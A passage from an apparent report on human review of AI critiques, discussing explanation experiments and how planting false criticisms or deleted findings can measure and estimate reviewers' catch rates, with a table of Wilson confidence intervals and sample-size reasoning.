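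The closest test is an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which compared one combined AI recommendation with separate recommendations for each type of input. It measured appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice or overriding wrong advice. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But the gain came from people following correct advice more often, and there was no sign that they noticed more errors.

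The experiments with arguments for and against an answer also gave conflicting results. Spitzer and colleagues relate the poor results of their ranked list to older research on fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. People think less about what a diagram leaves out when it shows more branches. Four explanations might reassure a reviewer more than one would, even if all four omit the power cut.

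Each explanation also takes time to read, so for now a second one seems worth trying mainly where the reviewer finds a passage difficult. It should be written by a different model or from a different brief, because agreement between two versions of the same reason from one model is very weak evidence that the reason is sound.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Planting errors measures how well people review, while the other procedures try to make them review better. Before the reviewers see the AI's critique, someone adds a few false criticisms, changes a figure in a suggested revision or deletes a correct finding. Afterwards, the team counts how many of these errors the reviewers caught and corrects the rest.

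Researchers have long tested reviewers in a similar way. Liu and colleagues cite a 1998 study that used a fictitious manuscript to evaluate peer reviewers. Planted errors are also common in experiments with AI, but no study described here has used them as a routine check on a working team.

A team that plants only a few errors will learn very little about its true catch rate. The table shows the range of true catch rates that fits a result of 70% of planted errors caught (a 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method).

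| Planted | Caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

Ten planted errors are too few for the team to tell whether it misses one error in nine or three in five. A team that catches 74% of errors in the long run still has about a 5% chance of catching all ten, so even a perfect score isn't very reassuring. The uncertainty is larger than the table shows if some planted errors are much harder to catch than others, or if one careless reviewer handles several of them.

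Uncertainty in the catch rate matters when the team uses that rate to estimate how many of the AI's own false criticisms reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 7 of 10 planted false criticisms and reject 14 that the AI made itself. If they catch both kinds equally often, the AI made about 14 / 0.7 = 20 false criticisms, and reviewers missed about 6. But if the true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%, they could have missed between 2 and 21.

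A busy team can, over time, collect enough data to estimate how often its reviewers catch false criticisms. If its AI makes 200 comments a week and someone plants one false criticism for every 20, the team will have 100 planted criticisms after ten weeks. Comparing two procedures takes longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 70% to 80%, the team would need about 290 planted criticisms under each procedure, which would take more than half a year for each.

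Planting false comments might also make reviewers more careful. If 2 of an AI's 100 comments are wrong, a reviewer has little reason to check any of them. Adding 5 false ones makes 7 wrong out of 105, so each check is more than three times as likely to find an error. By the reasoning in the maze experiments, checking would be worth more than three times as much effort if reviewers care as much about catching planted errors as real ones. If planting does make reviewers more careful, a team that stops doing it will probably catch a smaller share of errors than it measured.

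A team can test whether reviewers look for problems the AI missed by deleting a correct finding from its critique. For example, if engineers have already confirmed that a specification lacks a power-cut requirement, the team could remove that point from the critique and see which reviewers raise it. Other reviewers should get the same specification without a critique. If 60% of them notice the problem and only 20% of those with the critique do, the critique is narrowing the search. If 20% of both groups notice it, the problem is hard to find, and taking the AI away won't help.

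Planting errors takes skilled work, because a false criticism that nobody would believe measures nothing. It also wastes some of the reviewers' time, and they may resent it if they think their manager is trying to catch them out. The worst outcome is that a planted error remains in the finished document. If a team removes the low-temperature alarm from a suggested revision to see who notices, a second person needs to be responsible for restoring it.
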